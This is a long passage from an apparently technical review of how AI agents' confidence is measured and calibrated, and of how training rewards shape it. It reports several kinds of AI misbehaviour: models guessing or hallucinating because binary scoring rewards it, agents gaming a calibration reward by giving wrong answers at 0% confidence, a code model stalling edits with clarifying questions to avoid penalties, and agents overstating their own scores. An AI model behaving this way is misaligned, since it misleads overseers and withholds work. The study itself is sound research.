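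|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.424 | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.686 | 0.031 | 0.604 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | 0.382 | 0.142 | 0.607 | 0.686 |

The large fall in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that the 48 features help. A method fitted to graded attempts can reduce ECE by learning that success on such a hard test is rare and lowering all its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling, a standard correction that also uses graded attempts, and it only reached an ECE of 0.436. But temperature scaling has a single parameter, which can't lower a confidence of 80% below 50%, whereas the constant b can. The AUROC, which a uniform correction can't improve, rose by only 0.04.

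The most important features often described the first or last step, especially on GPQA. Seven of the eight benchmarks consist of questions with an answer to find, and Zhang and colleagues classify only GAIA as agentic. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work on a long software repair.

The main practical obstacle is that the method needs graded attempts. Zhang and colleagues used 165 for GAIA, 448 for GPQA and 500 for each of the other benchmarks. A language model graded them and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so some grades were wrong. The method also requires word probabilities, which the makers of many leading models don't provide.

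Grades from other tasks can sometimes substitute for grades from the target task. A version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself. But a version trained on MMLU-Pro was poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, with an ECE of 0.504. Its AUROC of 0.645 matched that of the version trained on that exam, so it ranked attempts equally well but overestimated how often they would succeed. Training on all seven other benchmarks gave a better ECE on GAIA than training on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse AUROC. A developer starting with a general version would still want some graded repairs from the login service to set the overall level of confidence.

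### Why the end is too late

A score that uses the last step arrives after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the damage. If the agent puts a faulty fix on the live login service at step 8, users are already locked out by the time the score at step 10 shows a 20% chance of success. The score is still useful because the developer can start cleaning up.

In web research, waiting until the end of a task to act on low confidence does little harm, but only because searching and reading leave nothing to undo. Li and colleagues compared a harness that made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped with one that let it finish and restarted the task if its final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models they tested and on all three benchmarks. Confidence halfway through an attempt was too weak a signal to act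 on. Of the attempts below 80% confidence at that point, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all attempts. Of the attempts below 80% at the end, 95% had failed.

When an action has lasting effects, the decision to intervene has to come before the harmful action. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as the expected value of intervening now minus the expected value of letting the agent continue. In the earlier example, a fix saves an hour if it works and loses ten hours if it fails on the live service. At 70% confidence, letting the agent deploy it has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 hours. A 15-minute review that catches any fault raises this to 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 hours, an advantage of 2.75 hours. If the agent is instead about to edit a private copy, where a fault loses only 15 minutes, the same review would waste about ten minutes on average.

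A harness can sometimes hold back consequential actions until the final confidence score is available. If the agent does all its work on a copy of the login service, the developer can read the score before any changes reach the live system. This doesn't help when the agent has to act on the world to continue, for example by emailing a customer and waiting for the reply.

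## When agents use tools and how the results change their confidence

An agent that doubts one of its steps can often check before acting. If it is unsure whether a library function still takes the same arguments while repairing the login service, it can look the function up. The lookup takes time and may return the wrong answer, so the agent has to judge whether to do it, and then how much more confident the result should make it.

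### When a call pays

Suppose the agent is right with probability p if it relies on memory and with probability r if it uses the tool. An error costs L and a call costs k, both measured in minutes of the developer's time. Without the call, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. With it, the expected cost is (1 − r)L + k. The call therefore pays when

(r − p)L > k.

Suppose a tool call takes 1 minute, a wrong answer loses 10 minutes, and the agent's answer after a call is right 80% of the time. Calling then loses 3 minutes on average, including the call itself, so the agent should call only if its answer from memory is less than 70% likely to be right. At 60%, relying on memory loses 4 minutes on average and the agent should call, while at 75% it loses only 2.5 and the agent shouldn't.

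An agent that overestimates p calls its tools too rarely. If p is 0.6 but the agent believes it is 0.75, it skips a call that would have saved a minute on average. An agent that overestimates r calls its tools too often. If p is 0.75 and the agent believes r is 0.95, it makes a call that wastes half a minute. If it overestimates both by 15 points, the errors cancel and it decides correctly, so an overconfident agent doesn't necessarily use its tools badly.

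The probability r describes the agent and the tool together, because a good search engine is little help to an agent that words its queries badly or misreads the results. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Tool-Using Language Agents*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) presented an early method for adjusting an agent's probabilities to how effective its tools are.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, similarly distinguish need from utility. Need is how poorly the model does without the tool, and utility is how much the tool improves the result. Utility can't exceed need, so if p is 0.95, even a perfect tool adds only 5 points. In the example, that is worth half a minute, which is less than the call takes.

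### Too few calls and too many

Wu and colleagues gave seven models 500 requests to describe entities from real chat logs. Another language model extracted the claims from each description and checked them. Each model handled every request without searching, then with a required search, then with the choice of whether to search. The last column of the table takes the better of the first two results for each request, ignoring the cost of searching. The percentages are the share of requests on which the model searched.

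| Factuality score | Never searching | Always searching | Free choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
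| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Models can search too rarely or too often. Mistral never searched, even though searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. Gemma, Llama and one of the Qwen models searched on nearly every request, although searching on about 60% of them would have been enough.

Searching the right amount and choosing when to search are separate abilities, much like calibration and discrimination. GPT-OSS-120B searched half as often as would have been best, but it chose well when to search. It scored 0.72, while searching on a random 30% of requests would have given it about 0.66. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as it should have, but it scored no better than if it had never searched.

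The hindsight column makes the models look worse than they are because its figures partly reflect luck. GPT-5.5 chose its words with some randomness, so two attempts at the same request can differ even if searching didn't help. If an agent is right 85% of the time and makes two independent attempts, always picking the better one would make it right 98% of the time.

Hindsight also makes sensible calls look wasteful. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts a search as unnecessary if the agent gives the same answer without it. In the example above, a call is worth making at p = 0.6, even though the agent would have been right without it on most such questions. The study also counts a search as missed whenever the agent gets a step wrong without searching. This is too strict on agents that don't search, since the search might have failed too.

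In the study by Wu and colleagues, Llama made a clearer mistake with the calculator. It called the calculator on 97% of the problems in GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, and solved 2% of them. When the researchers limited the calculator to 20% of the problems, Llama solved 14%. Llama often failed to use the calculator properly, so r was lower than p, but it kept calling the calculator anyway.

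Wu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict from the network's internal activations whether the model needed help. For most of the open models, it predicted need better than the model's own answers to questions like "Do you need help?" On the entity requests, using the classifier to decide when to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79. But on GSM-Hard it lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43, because it sent 43% of the problems to the calculator, compared with 5% when Mistral made the choice. A second kind of classifier, which predicted whether the tool would help, improved little on the models' own choices. This makes sense, since p depends only on the model and the question, while r also depends on what the tool will return.

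### Easy cases and missed searches

Models can look much better on this decision when the test questions fall into two clearly different groups. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested commercial models with their vendors' own search tools on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half tested textbook knowledge, and half came from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended as far as the researchers knew. One of the news questions asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question included a "not enough information" option.

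GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the textbook questions. Deciding whether to search is easy in both cases, because p is close to 1 for the textbook questions and far lower for the news questions. Most of the requests Wu and colleagues used fall in between, where a small error in p or r can change the decision.

The two models may also have responded partly to the wording of the questions. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 textbook questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model on roughly how often it searched and answered correctly, minus how often it failed to search. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one. A developer's question about a library function usually has no such cue, even if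 the function changed last week.

Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the others it chose "not enough information". Overestimating p can't explain those 90 cases, because the model had indicated that it didn't know. It may have underestimated the tool, or it may not have connected its doubt with the search. The instructions may also have discouraged it from searching. Mistral was told to search only for current information or obscure facts, while GPT-5 mini was not, because of a mistake in the code. But Grok received the same instruction as Mistral and searched freely.

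### Confidence that doesn't guide action

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, looked for this kind of disconnection by measuring seven models' confidence in one conversation and their behaviour in another. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, all of which now have successors.

In the search experiment, each model answered 400 trivia questions and gave its confidence, either by stating a number or through the probability it assigned to its answer being true. In a separate conversation, it saw the same questions and could request a search that would give "reliably correct answers", but was told to do so only if it was unsure. Under the rule, r is 1, but L and k have no values, so there is no set confidence level below which the model should search. Pal and colleagues therefore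 tested only whether the model searched less often as its confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its questions that the model answered without searching. A score of 1 means that the model searched less often in each group than in the less confident group before it.

Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's probabilities had almost no relation to when they searched.

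The moderate scores are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem, because even a model that follows a fixed threshold perfectly can score below 1. If it searches on exactly the less confident half of the questions, five groups tie at one search rate and five at another, and the correlation is 0.87 with the usual treatment of ties. If it knows most of the answers and searches only on the least confident tenth, the correlation is 0.52. The scores near zero are harder to explain this way.

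In the betting experiment, the models forecast 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then bet up to $100 on each at odds taken from the site. A model that forecasts a 60% chance when the odds imply 45% should bet on "yes". Each model bet on the side its forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and for the GPT models the rate was often below 50%. In an earlier warm-up, the models bet on a fair coin at odds of 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, so they could do the arithmetic.

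The coin toss can't show whether a model simply bets on the more likely outcome, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. Betting that way would be a mistake if, for example, the model estimates that an event has a 40% chance and the market's estimate is 30%. The model should then bet on "yes", even though "no" is more likely. The printed instructions for the Metaculus bets also contain only one worked example, a bet on "yes", while those for the coin give one of each. Either this mistake or the one-sided example could have produced some of the contradictory bets.

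In the last experiment, researchers told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models abandoned them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly kept the answers they were confident in and abandoned the others, with average scores of 0.84 and 0.88 on the same scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44, and on graduate-level science questions it was slightly more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

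Pal and colleagues conclude that good calibration doesn't guarantee consistent action, because the correlation between the two averaged only 0.17 across all the experiments. The four correlations for betting ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, while the two for search were 0.46 and 0.69. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so none of these results can establish whether calibration and consistency are correlated.

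### Nine contracts for a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a second experiment, with money at stake. Each model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for a short Python task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined each offer, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in its context. The researchers ran 512 such sequences and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting everything or declining everything would have earned nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer.

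A contractor who only wants to maximise average profit should accept a contract whenever the chance of success is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions closely followed their stated chances of success, and their thresholds for accepting reflected some risk aversion. The decisions were still poor because the stated chances were too high. If a model's stated chance is 70% but its true chance is 40%, it accepts the contract and loses 20 cents on average.

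Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 changed almost nothing and roughly broke even throughout. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%, even after failing about half the time. The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, as they had become only slightly better at judging which tasks they could solve. The instructions had encouraged caution by describing failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

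### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies score consistency. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best fitted the decisions after the fact, then counted how many of those decisions it predicted. This test is lenient because a model that accepted 95% of contracts regardless of its estimates would still score at least 95%, since a threshold of zero predicts that it always accepts. The model that searches on exactly the least confident tenth of questions would score 100% on this test and 0.52 on Pal and colleagues' test.

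The studies also differ in when the researchers asked for confidence. Barkan and colleagues had the model write its chance of success and then its decision on the same line. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so it would be unlikely to write "no" straight after "90%", even if its judgement of the task did not depend on the number. Pal and colleagues asked in separate conversations, where the model cannot see its earlier number and may judge the task differently the second time.

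In a side experiment using the user-challenge design, the researchers asked three small open models to add their confidence to the end of their first answer. Consistency rose by 0.19 when confidence was measured by how often repeated answers agreed, but by only 0.01 when it was measured by the probability of the answer being true. Telling the models to answer briefly produced gains of 0.10 and 0.02 respectively, so stating a number in the same conversation probably helps somewhat.

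However, chance differences between conversations can't explain much of the betting result. Pal and colleagues had the models bet under two different goals, in separate conversations, and the models chose the same side about 90% of the time. Because these consistent bets contradicted the forecasts, asking for a bet seems to produce a different judgement from asking for a forecast. This may be partly because the models saw the market's odds when betting but not when forecasting.

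A direct test would ask the same models the same trivia questions under three conditions: the model states its confidence and then decides whether to search, it decides first and then states its confidence, or it does each in a separate conversation. If decisions match stated confidence only when the model states its confidence first, then stating it shapes the decision. The experiment by Barkan and colleagues would then show that models can follow a confidence estimate they have just written, but not that they use one when nobody asks for it.

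A developer can have the harness apply the rule without waiting for the answer. The harness can get p from the agent and r from records of how well past calls worked. The developer also knows better than the agent how much harm an error on the login service would do.

### What a result does to confidence

After a tool call returns, the agent should become more confident if the result supports its answer and less confident if it doesn't. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, propose that the kind of tool matters. They distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, which return information of uncertain quality, from verification tools, such as a code interpreter, which run something and return the result.

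In a pilot study, Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three settings: answering from memory, using a tool because the prompt told it to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to do so. With tools, the model searched for answers to factual questions from the NQ and HotpotQA datasets and ran Python code for competition mathematics. To compare the settings on the same questions, they averaged the model's stated confidence only on those it got wrong in all three.

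Confidence was higher when the trained agent used search than when the model answered from memory, rising from 0.879 to 0.948 on NQ and from 0.859 to 0.967 on HotpotQA. With the code interpreter, confidence fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on MATH-500 and by about as much on two sets of harder problems.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, from which the agent can learn that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns results, with no indication of whether they answer the agent's question. The agent may then treat the search itself as evidence that it researched the question well, or treat a passage as support because it shares words with the question. For example, an agent that searches for the login service's error message might find a page with the same message, posted by someone whose problem had a different cause.

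The explanation is plausible, but the pilot paired search with factual questions and code with mathematics, so the type of task could be responsible. Training also accounts for part of the change. When the model searched only because the prompt told it to, its confidence rose to 0.901 on NQ, about a third of the full increase, and to 0.911 on HotpotQA, about half. Returning irrelevant passages for some searches would test the "homework" idea. If confidence still rose, searching alone would be enough to raise it.

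### What the pilot measured

Xuan and colleagues say that search made calibration markedly worse. Their measure can't show that, because it leaves out every question the model got right in at least one setting, and search produced many more right answers. On NQ, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%.

The last column gives a rough minimum for the model's overall overconfidence, calculated by subtracting its overall accuracy from its confidence on the questions it always missed. This assumes the model was at least as confident on the remaining questions.

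| | Accuracy | Confidence on questions always missed | Minimum overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, from memory | 15.5% | 87.9% | 72 points |
| NQ, search by prompt | 34.3% | 90.1% | 56 points |
| NQ, search after training | 43.1% | 94.8% | 52 points |
| MATH-500, from memory | 63.4% | 97.1% | 34 points |
| MATH-500, code by prompt | 48.6% | 91.3% | 43 points |
| MATH-500, code after training | 77.0% | 89.0% | 12 points |

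The estimates fit the two cases that can be checked. Elsewhere in the paper, Xuan and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.528 for the trained search agent on NQ and 0.151 for the trained code agent on MATH-500, both slightly above the minimum.

On NQ, search probably made the model better calibrated overall, though it also made the model more confident in its remaining mistakes. On HotpotQA, the same estimate barely changed, from 67 to 69 points. When the model used the code interpreter only because of the prompt, its confidence on the questions it missed fell by 6 points but its accuracy fell by 15, so its overconfidence probably grew.

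The code agent was not well calibrated in absolute terms either. On the two harder problem sets, its calibration error was about 0.69, worse than the search agent's on NQ. Code can run without an error and still compute the wrong thing. The engineering agents in *OWE-Bench* tested their work for hours and still overestimated their scores by about 20 points.

The pilot supports a narrower claim. After a search, an agent gives fewer wrong answers, but the wrong ones come with higher confidence and are harder to pick out. This matters to a developer who checks only the answers that the agent doubts.

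An agent's calibration also depends on the quality of its search. In the pilot, the trained agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the live web. On a different set of factual questions, the same kind of agent got 34.8% right with that copy and 76.2% with a commercial web search service. With the commercial service, even an agent that always stated 100% confidence would be overconfident by only 24 points, while the trained agent's calibration error with the old Wikipedia was 0.61. If an agent states about the same confidence whatever it searches, it will look well or badly calibrated depending on how good the search is.

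### Agents that browse for hard answers

Xuan and colleagues tested models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and left open how the effect changes with size. The results for larger systems come mainly from BrowseComp and benchmarks modelled on it, where an agent has to find a short, obscure answer on the web. *LoHoSearch* (2026) reproduces BrowseComp's instruction, which asks for an explanation, then the exact answer, then a confidence score, so the agent rates its answer just after arguing for it.

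*BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) used Chinese websites and tested finished search products. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used Korean websites and gave every model the same search engine, with up to ten searches per question.

| | Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Chinese | 42.9% | 9 points |
| Doubao, standard mode | Chinese | 18.7% | 37 points |
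| Doubao, deep search | Chinese | 26.0% | 61 points |
| Perplexity Research | Chinese | 22.6% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Korean | 45.7% | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Korean | 30.7% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.1 | Korean | 30.7% | 27 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Korean | 30.0% | 18 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Korean | 11.3% | 57 points |

Large calibration errors are common here but not inevitable. OpenAI's product had an error of 9 points in 2025, and in 2026 three models with almost the same accuracy had errors of 18, 27 and 38. The table doesn't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. Gemini's error must be mostly overconfidence, because the confidence of a model that is right 11% of the time can't be more than 11 points too low. GPT-5.5's accuracy and calibration error alone aren't enough to determine the direction of its error.

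Doubao's results resemble the pilot's, in that its deep search mode was more accurate than its standard mode but much worse calibrated. But the modes may differ in more than how much they search, and every model in the Korean test had a search tool. Measuring how search affects a large model's confidence would require running the same model on the same questions with and without the tool, and reporting calibration over all the questions.

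The choice of questions probably adds to the errors, as with the tasks in *OWE-Bench*. The Korean questions had to be hard to answer by direct search, whereas for an ordinary question, a page that matches most of the details is usually the right one.

The confidence scores can still be useful for choosing which answers to keep. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that on the original BrowseComp, almost no answers were correct below 70% confidence, while above 95%, accuracy was more than double the overall average, which for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 30%. But at 90% to 94% confidence, even the best model, DeepSeek, was right only 53% of the time. A developer could therefore have the agent search again whenever its confidence is below 70%, and treat "95%" as somewhat better than even odds.

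## How training rewards shape confidence

When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics or code, the reward is usually 1 if a program confirms that the attempt succeeded and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent also states a probability of success, q, while its true chance is p. Its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

whatever q is. An agent repairing the login service earns the same whether it states 5%, 60% or 100%, so this reward does nothing to correct a wrong number.

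In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, and its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time and states 100% confidence on every question would get exactly these scores. On six datasets it had not trained on, the model was about as accurate as the untrained model (53.9% against 53.3%), but its ECE was higher (0.46 against 0.40). Training had raised its confidence as a side effect, and the reward did not penalize overconfidence.

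### Guessing when failure costs nothing

Binary scoring also affects whether a model answers at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with chance p of being right scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score however small p is. The paper describes a model A that admits when it is unsure and never makes anything up, and a similar model B that always guesses. B scores higher on most current benchmarks, which pushes developers who tune their models for those benchmarks towards B. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

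Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh the main ones. Scoring that gives partial credit may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that WildBench, which grades answers to real chats on a ten-point scale, still seems to rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

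This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. On such a test, a guess scores the same whether the model adds "5% sure" or "100% sure".

An agent's guesses can also do damage that the score doesn't count. If a training environment gives 1 for a working fix, 0 for a broken one and 0 for stopping to report a problem, deploying has a higher expected reward than stopping whenever the fix has any chance of working. The developer with the live login service needed that chance to be at least 91%. A reward of −10 for a broken fix would reproduce that threshold, but it would be far too strict for a fix that a colleague reviews first. This concern is weaker for steps the agent can undo. For example, a failed edit to a private copy may show the agent what is wrong, and it can try again before anyone scores the result.

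Penalties can make a model too cautious. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes how the company, which makes a code editor, trains its model on feedback from users. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

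### Scoring the stated probability

Damani and colleagues reward the number itself. Their reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

With q = 0.6, a right answer earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36. As with the Brier score, the squared error averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

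Suppose an agent's expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that its answer is right and q is the confidence it states. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the agent does best by stating its true probability. The first term grows with p, so the agent also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.6, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 100% gives 0.20.

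Not every strictly proper rule works here. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest q is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p is 0.5. An answer the agent knows is wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the agent would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Squared error avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

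The researchers trained the same model with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with a separate model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
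| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The new reward reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. Much of the drop in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the model learning the right average confidence. A model that stated 62% confidence on every question would have a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model's score was 0.21, only slightly better, so it had learned only a little about which questions it would get wrong.

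The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating q. Asking the model trained with the binary reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Damani and colleagues concede that calibration errors on unfamiliar data are often still high, and that the model may assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

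### When giving up pays almost as well

Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found that search made a small agent more confident in its mistakes, tried this reward on search agents and found a flaw. When the stated confidence is 0%, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer also earns 0. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

In theory, trying still earns more than giving up, but only slightly more on hard questions. An agent with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2² = 0.04 on average if it reports that chance honestly, and 0 if it gives up. Qwen2.5-3B answered 22.3% of the NQ questions correctly when trained with this reward, compared with 43.1% when trained with the ordinary reward. With this reward, its ECE was excellent because it reported low confidence in its many wrong answers.

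Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, uses a different formula for each outcome:

- a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q²

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the agent states. Whether the agent does best by stating its true probability depends on the weights β₁ and β₂. As q rises, the expected reward changes at the rate 2pβ₁(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)β₂q. Setting this to zero gives

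q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

If the weights are equal, an agent earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right (q = p). If β₁ is twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating 67%. The paper's July 2026 conference version gives both weights as 0.5 in the main experiments, so the agents had no incentive to misstate their chances. With these weights, an honest agent with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.22 on average instead of 0.04.

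Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, with the old copy of Wikipedia used in the pilot. They also tested the agents on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that the agents had not trained on. These are the results for the 3B model.

| Reward | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE | SimpleQA-verified accuracy | SimpleQA-verified ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
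| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Minus the squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Minus a third of the squared error | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The fall from 0.610 to 0.192 is the largest reduction the paper reports, at 68%. On the same questions, ECE fell by 66% for the 7B model and 63% for Qwen3-4B, and their accuracy changed by less than half a point.

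Apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers, the rewards in the last two rows should train the same agent. With both weights at 0.5, the last row's reward is 1.5 − 0.5(1 − q)² for a right answer and −0.5q² for a wrong one, which is exactly 1.5 times the reward in the row above. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. The margin-separated version did slightly better for all three models, but chance differences between training runs, or the relative size of the format penalty, are more likely causes than the formula. Giving the squared error less weight than correctness prevented the collapse.

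The same agents were also better calibrated when they used a commercial web search service. ECE fell from 0.213 to 0.175 for the 3B model, from 0.204 to 0.176 for the 7B model and from 0.140 to 0.034 for Qwen3-4B. AUROC rose for the 3B model but fell for the other two, so part of the improvement came from a better average level of confidence.

Xuan and colleagues trained a new agent with a code interpreter for mathematics, so the result shows that the method works for mathematics but doesn't show that confidence learned from search carries over. On MATH-500, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.151 to 0.057, while accuracy stayed at 77%. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, ECE fell only from 0.692 to 0.573.

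### Confidence of 0% or 100%

A reward that favours q = p doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it. The 3B agent trained with the margin-separated reward had almost identical ECE and Brier scores (0.303 and 0.303 on NQ, 0.192 and 0.191 on SimpleQA-verified). The two measures are equal when an agent states only 0% or 100%, because each is then the share of all answers that are either right but marked 0% or wrong but marked 100%. Qwen3-4B's ECE and Brier scores are also nearly identical.

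One transcript fits this reading. Asked when Bombay became Mumbai, the agent found two conflicting dates, chose the wrong one and stated 0% confidence. An agent trained only on correctness had stated 100%. A confidence between the two would have fit the evidence better. On NQ, the trained agent would have had a better Brier score, about 0.25, if it had always stated its average success rate of 45.5%.

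GRPO may make models overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division pushes models towards overconfident predictions even when the reward is a strictly proper score. The effect is easiest to see with forecasts, where every attempt in a group faces the same outcome. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the model forecasts it with probability q. Training pushes q up when the event happens and down when it doesn't. With squared error and no division, the upward push is proportional to 1 − q and the downward push to q, so they balance where 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, at q = 0.7. The division makes all pushes about the same size, and since 70% of them are upward, the forecast keeps climbing towards 100%.

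*AlphaBet* (2026) tested this by training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events with and without the division. The model trained with it made forecasts that were too extreme, and its probability scores were significantly worse, though accuracy did not differ significantly. Something similar could happen to a search agent when its attempts at a question are all right or all wrong, because the attempts then differ only in their stated confidence. Retraining the search agents without the division would show whether it explains their all-or-nothing confidence.

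### Training on long tasks

A repair takes many steps, and the agent may need to report its confidence long before anyone can check the result. Hathidara therefore compares the confidence at every step with the outcome of the whole attempt. In his main experiment, he trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in ALFWorld for 120 rounds, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round. The training used group averages but did not divide by the standard deviation.

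ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward, compared with 0.02 for a model trained only to write its confidence in the right format. Most of the gain came from the agent recognising at the first step which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. One version gave the squared error the same full weight that had halved the 3B search agent's accuracy, so this weighting doesn't always lead agents to give up.

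Hathidara also trained the model on recorded attempts. On WebShop, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, but a predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.80. On ALFWorld and TextWorld, a set of text games, that simple predictor beat the trained confidence. The choice of scoring rule made little difference on WebShop, where six versions scored between 0.82 and 0.88, and training without a calibration reward scored 0.56. These are small models in simulated environments, and Hathidara ran each version of the live training only once.

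Training that only lowers confidence would not suit every long task. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), which trains an agent on the gap between its prediction and the later result, found mostly failures predicted with too much confidence on single-turn tasks, but successes predicted with too little confidence on a multi-turn assistant task.

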